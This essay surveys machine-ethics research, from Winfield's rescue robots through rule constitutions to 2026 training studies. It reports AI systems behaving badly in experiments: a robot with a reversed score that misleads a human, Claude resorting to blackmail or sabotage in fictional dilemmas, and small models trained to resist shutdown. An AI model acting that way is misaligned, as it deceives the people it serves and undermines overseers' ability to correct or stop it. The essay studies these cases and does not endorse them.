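*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one of the first physical robots of this kind, from a laboratory in Bristol. The robot has a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that predicts the result of each action it could take next.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot can go left, right or straight ahead, or stand still. The program scores each predicted outcome for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a slow collision.

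| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot then chooses an action by a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it goes right and bumps into them. The rule puts the person's safety first instead of adding up the danger to both. If the designers had scored a collision as 6 for each party, going right would total 12 and standing still only 10, but the robot would still go right.

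In the laboratory, a second small wheeled robot stood in for the person. It could not detect the hole, which was only a marked area, and drove straight towards it. Twice a second, the consequence engine simulated the next ten seconds for up to about 30 possible moves. Because there were so many moves to compare, the team replaced the table with a formula that scored points on a grid. The first robot rescued the second in every run by driving into its path, which triggered the second robot's collision avoidance and turned it away. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the researchers told the first robot where the hole was, so the experiment tested how it chose its moves but not how well it could sense its surroundings.

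The researchers then added another robot to stand in for a second person in danger. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs. The robot rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to rescue one, but it started towards one, turned round when it detected the danger to the other, and arrived too late for either.

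The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. That is sensible, but much of this failure had little to do with ethics. A rule to stick with whichever person the robot noticed first would probably have saved somebody in most of those runs. A later robot, which Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, has a similar safeguard. It overrides its current course only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2.

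Trial runs can miss rare failures. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rebuilt the case as software on a grid of 25 squares and used a program that checks every possible course of events. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. This proof is better evidence about the robot's behaviour than 33 runs, but it assumes that the numbers ranking a fall as worse than a collision are right, and that the list putting humans before robots is too.

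Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's opinion that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action. This is a weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow its rules and cannot justify what it does. In *Could we make a moral machine?* (2016), Winfield was surprised to learn that a robot doesn't need to be sentient to be ethical. That seems right in this limited sense of "ethical". The robot is also closer to moral judgement than one that blocks an attacker's arm to stop a noise, because its rule responds to the danger to the person. For the same reason, it would not intervene in a stage fight if it predicted that nobody would get hurt.

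### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used similar machinery to build three robots that behaved very differently. They imagined someone playing a shell game against a swindler, with help from a robot that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory, two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall acted this out with two large buttons on the floor. One robot played the human and had no information about which button was correct. The assistant had that information and could walk to either button, point to either button, or do nothing.

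The assistant inferred which button the human was heading for from the direction of movement. It then predicted where both of them would end up after each of its five actions, assuming that the human would go wherever it pointed. The 2016 version of the paper sets out how it scored the results:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres between the human and the wrong button. If the buttons are a metre apart, q is about 0.08 when the human ends up at the wrong one and almost 1 when they end up at the right one. The assistant also works out a q for itself in the same way. The three robots differ only in which number they maximise:

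- The ethical robot maximises the human's q.
- The competitive robot maximises its own q.
- The aggressive robot maximises the human's q multiplied by −1.

When the human heads for the wrong button, the ethical robot scores doing nothing at about 0.08 and pointing to the right button at almost 1, so it points. The aggressive robot scores the same two options at −0.08 and almost −1, so it does nothing. When the human heads for the right button, the aggressive robot points to the wrong one. The competitive robot walks to the right button in either case, and gets in the human's way if the human is going there too. The robots behaved like this in the three runs shown for each case.

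Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", and anyone who has read the three scoring rules could have predicted it. It is still useful as a physical demonstration of the robot with the reversed weight on fear. All three assistants track the human equally well and predict the same paths, so the ethical difference between them is in how they evaluate outcomes. Better sensors would not make the aggressive robot kinder, and would probably make it better at misleading people. Vanderelst and Winfield had already written in 2017 that the way a robot combines its predictions into one value "determines which ethical rules it implements", and that how to select those rules was largely unsolved.

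The designers also made an ethically important choice outside the line they changed when they decided that the human's distance from the wrong button was worth measuring. Without a number in the program for how things turned out for the human, nobody could have made the robot helpful or spiteful by changing a sign.

The designers supplied the scoring rule separately, as they would the utility function in Boyles's top-down agents. Vanderelst and Winfield worried that someone else could easily replace it. A manufacturer could add subtle unethical behaviour for profit, or hackers could alter the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. The two researchers came to doubt whether it is wise to put explicit ethics into safety-critical robots at all. A robot that learns its values from cries has the same weakness, because someone could reverse the sign of its weight on fear.

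### Testing a reason

If the evaluation can't come from the sensors, designers need another way to decide what it should be. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose three principles, based largely on Kant. The principles determine what would have to be true for an action to be ethical, and observation is used only to check whether it is true.

They evaluate what they call an action plan, which combines an action with the agent's reasons for it. In their main example, someone sees watches on open display in a shop and decides to steal one:

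(I want an item on display) and (I can get away with stealing it) ⇒ I steal it

The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the action. The plan has to state the reasons as generally as the agent holds them. It mentions an item rather than a watch because what matters to this thief is wanting the thing and getting away with it.

The first principle, generalization, requires that the agent can rationally believe its reasons could still apply, and that it could still act on them, if everyone with those reasons acted on them too. The thief's plan fails this test because if everyone stole whenever they wanted something and could get away with it, shops would install better security, and the thief could no longer get away with it. To confirm this, a machine might ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. Their answers are facts, but they bear on the verdict only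 because the principle makes them relevant.

Whether a plan passes the test can depend on the facts. Suppose a driverless ambulance is programmed to use its siren whenever that would save time, even when there is no emergency. The plan fails if surveys show that drivers would start to ignore sirens that ambulances used on every trip. If drivers would keep giving way, it passes and must then be checked against the other two principles.

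The test gives a less satisfying answer about the blow. Suppose the attacker's plan is "I am angry with someone weaker than me, so I hit them". If everyone in that position did the same, this attacker would still be angry and the victim would still be weaker, so the plan seems to pass. The principle of autonomy does better because it forbids plans that the agent must rationally regard as inconsistent with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Serious injury interferes with many plans, so a damaging punch is wrong, though a boxer's consent can excuse one. This principle might allow a slap that stings but interrupts nothing, but the third principle, which requires maximising utility, would probably forbid it. Whether a blow is judged wrong can therefore depend on which principles the robot is given.

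Kim, Hooker and Donaldson consider the objection that a single premise, "machines ought to have our values no matter what", could connect facts about people to moral conclusions. They agree that it could, but ask what would justify the premise. The same question applies to their own principles. They answer that reasons are universal, so if a reason justifies my action, it justifies the same action for anyone it applies to. Someone who overrides other people's plans therefore endorses having their own plans overridden, which Kim, Hooker and Donaldson regard as a contradiction. However, an attacker who accepts that a stronger person would be justified in hitting him does not obviously contradict himself, even if he hates the thought of being hit. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson leave the full defence of their principles to other works.

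### Keeping moral reasons in their own module

Fixed principles are hard to adjust when a case turns out badly. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design whose moral part people can read and correct. GRACE divides an AI agent into three modules. The moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the decision-making module picks the most useful action of those types, and a guard blocks any other action. The decision-making module can be almost any existing AI system, but the moral module has to reason in explicit logic.

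The moral module stores rules that link kinds of facts to kinds of actions, and an order of priority for when the rules conflict. These rules are defaults, so a stronger reason can override one without deleting it. In the example of the room with the blow, one default might be "if someone is getting hurt, step in", and a higher-priority default might be "if both people have agreed to fight, stay out of it". The camera would help establish which conditions held.

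Jahn and colleagues use the example of an AI therapist that starts with two defaults, to protect private information and, with higher priority, to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the location as private and requires the therapist to protect it, so the therapist does nothing. A moral advisor, who might be a human overseer or a committee, then tells the system it should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable. The module adds this as a third default and ranks it above privacy.

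The correction contains an action, a better alternative and a reason, so it also covers later patients in similar danger. But if the next patient adds "please do not intervene", the new default conflicts with the default about patients' wishes, and neither is ranked above the other. GRACE then treats both reporting and not reporting as permissible and lets the decision-making module choose. This leaves the hardest moral question in the example, whether to override the wishes of someone in danger, to a module that was meant to handle only non-moral matters. An advisor could rank the two defaults afterwards, but only once somebody had noticed the conflict.

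The architecture has two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues have not yet tested how much the architecture reduces usefulness, how reliably it works in new situations, or whether it can take advice from real overseers.

The advisor's correction is a counterfactual about the past, because it compares what the machine did with what it should have done. Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Cognitive Prerequisites*, argue that moral machines need to construct such comparisons themselves. In their view, morality makes sense only where an agent could have chosen differently, so a moral agent must be able to represent the alternatives. They want machines to look ahead to possible futures and also look back, imagining what they would have gained or lost by acting otherwise. They think this is much richer than social learning, which they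 describe as mere mimicry.

Winfield's robot only looks ahead. If it could also look back over one of its 14 complete failures, it might work out that it would have rescued somebody by continuing towards the first person. Looking back could also help a robot to tell whether harm was a means or a side effect. In the footbridge case, the five would have died if the man's body had not stopped the trolley, so the plan depended on hitting him. On the side track, the five would have survived even if nobody had been standing there, so hitting someone there would be a side effect. A robot could reach these conclusions about causes without any moral view. It would again need an evaluation to count a rescue as a gain, or to treat harm as worse when it is a means than when it is a side effect. The aggressive assistant could also look back over its failures and learn to mislead people better.

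### Rules drafted from pictures

Writing every rule by hand would take a long time, and people would forget some. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models draft the rules instead. A constitution here is a list of rules in ordinary language that a robot's AI model receives with each request.

Google DeepMind's process for generating rules started with ordinary images of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and a second model edited the image. Gemini then generated several contexts for the new scene, wrote desirable, undesirable and neutral instructions for each, and drafted rules to prevent the undesirable ones. One rule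 was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The best method for combining thousands of rules into a constitution was to go through them one by one and add a rule only if the list did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

Rules drafted from single scenes tend to be too narrow or too rigid, so the researchers also had a model amend them. The model generates a situation in which following the rule would be a mistake, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. For example, a robot that followed Asimov's First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires it to minimise harm. After about ten rounds, the rules had usually become general and wordy. The process resembles the debate in which particularists find exceptions to moral rules and generalists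 write those exceptions into the rules, except that one model does both.

The researchers tested the constitutions on questions about whether an instruction was undesirable, and compared the models' answers with people's votes. Amending one generated constitution raised the answers' agreement with the votes from 68.7% to 80.6%. The highest agreement with any generated constitution was 84.3%, which was better than with human-written constitutions or with none. The comparison with no constitution is imperfect because models without one had to say whether the instruction was undesirable, while models with one had to say whether the instruction violated it.

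Sermanet and colleagues' method, which they call bottom-up, begins with images, but the idea that swinging a chainsaw near people is bad came from Gemini. The researchers prompted Gemini for something undesirable, and it had learned from human writing what people would count as undesirable. They give two reasons for writing down rules that a model can already produce. Smaller models on robots may have learned less, and people, who "have the final say" in this scheme, can read, dispute and edit a written list.

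Another of their experiments bears on the reversed robot. They told a model that its sense of good and bad was flipped and that it should call good things bad and bad things good, but that it still had to obey its constitution. Long, detailed constitutions withstood this better than short, general ones. That makes sense because a model needs very little moral judgement to apply a rule such as "I should avoid swinging my arm at high speed near any person", whereas applying a rule to do what is best for humanity depends almost entirely on the flipped judgement.

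### Whether reasons carry over to new cases

Developers can also use principles in training by giving a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. If Cohen is right that a principle explains why a fact matters, a learner that picks up the principle should handle unfamiliar cases better. Several experiments in 2026 tested this on language models, though not on robots.

The AI company Anthropic wanted to stop its model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by means such as blackmail or sabotage. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies in the training examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much larger set of such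 examples, with 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. This set also did better on a broader test of misconduct. Misconduct rose to 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the company's written principles. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

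The replies with reasons may also have been better in other ways, so it is hard to say how much the reasons contributed. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a simpler experiment that separates these effects more clearly. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. Trained only on examples, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to the new questions. It boxed 94.5% when each training example began with a first-person statement that it always puts its final answer in a box.

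But when the researchers replaced that sentence with an irrelevant one about the question belonging to a larger set, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. So a sentence that gave no reason produced about three fifths of the improvement. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why the first worked so well. "I always box my answers" is also more a policy than a reason, since it does not explain why anyone would want answers boxed.

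They then trained models with fuller reasons to care about animals or to resist being shut down. In both cases, the more explicit the reasons, the more strongly the trait appeared in new situations. Stating reasons therefore seems to help a model generalise whatever traits its trainers teach, including undesirable ones. This could help a robot extend a moral verdict from punches to slammed doors, but it gives no evidence that the reasons are good.

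Another Anthropic experiment shows why examples alone can leave the lesson unclear. Anthropic gave two models documents explaining the same preferences about cheese. One model's documents attributed them to a concern for affordable products, and the other's to a preference for American ones. Anthropic then trained both models on identical examples of these preferences. Each model extended the preferences to new subjects according to the explanation it was given, and Cohen's two promise-keepers differed in the same way.

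### Reading the principles and choosing them

A robot needs a way to apply its principles, however it gets them. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a clearly stated principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, what the principle requires in that case, and how to weigh it against other principles. Suppose a robot has the principles "prevent harm" and "respect people's choices", and sees two friends wrestling roughly. It has to judge whether bruises count as harm, whether the smaller friend is still a willing participant, and which principle comes first if they conflict.

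Razeghi supports this with a study by Buyl and colleagues of the data that developers use to train language models, in which people or other models compare two answers using stated principles. In a large share of these comparisons, the principles conflicted or none clearly applied. Labellers then had to use discretion, and the label did not record how they used it. They sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer. A company could therefore publish an admirable list of principles and train its model largely on judgements that the list did not determine.

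This is a strong objection to the idea that a list of principles is enough, and particularists would welcome it, but it is a weaker objection to having principles at all. A judge also has to interpret the law, but a written law still rules some decisions out, and a judge who gives reasons can be challenged. Razeghi recommends something similar for AI, with records of which principle overrode which and why. The experiment with flipped judgement also suggests that detailed rules can limit what a bad interpreter does with them. However, a robot with hundreds of specific rules is more likely to have one that fits the present case badly.

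Someone also has to choose the principles. Winfield wanted ethicists to do it, and Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution because laws and cultures differ. GRACE makes the moral advisor the "ultimate authority for normative guidance", but this doesn't ensure that the advisor is right. If the attacker in the robot's room were its advisor, he could tell the robot that it should not have blocked his arm, because the victim had insulted him. The moral module would add a default about insults and rank it above the one about people getting hurt. Anyone who inspected the robot, including the victim, could at least read the new rule and object.
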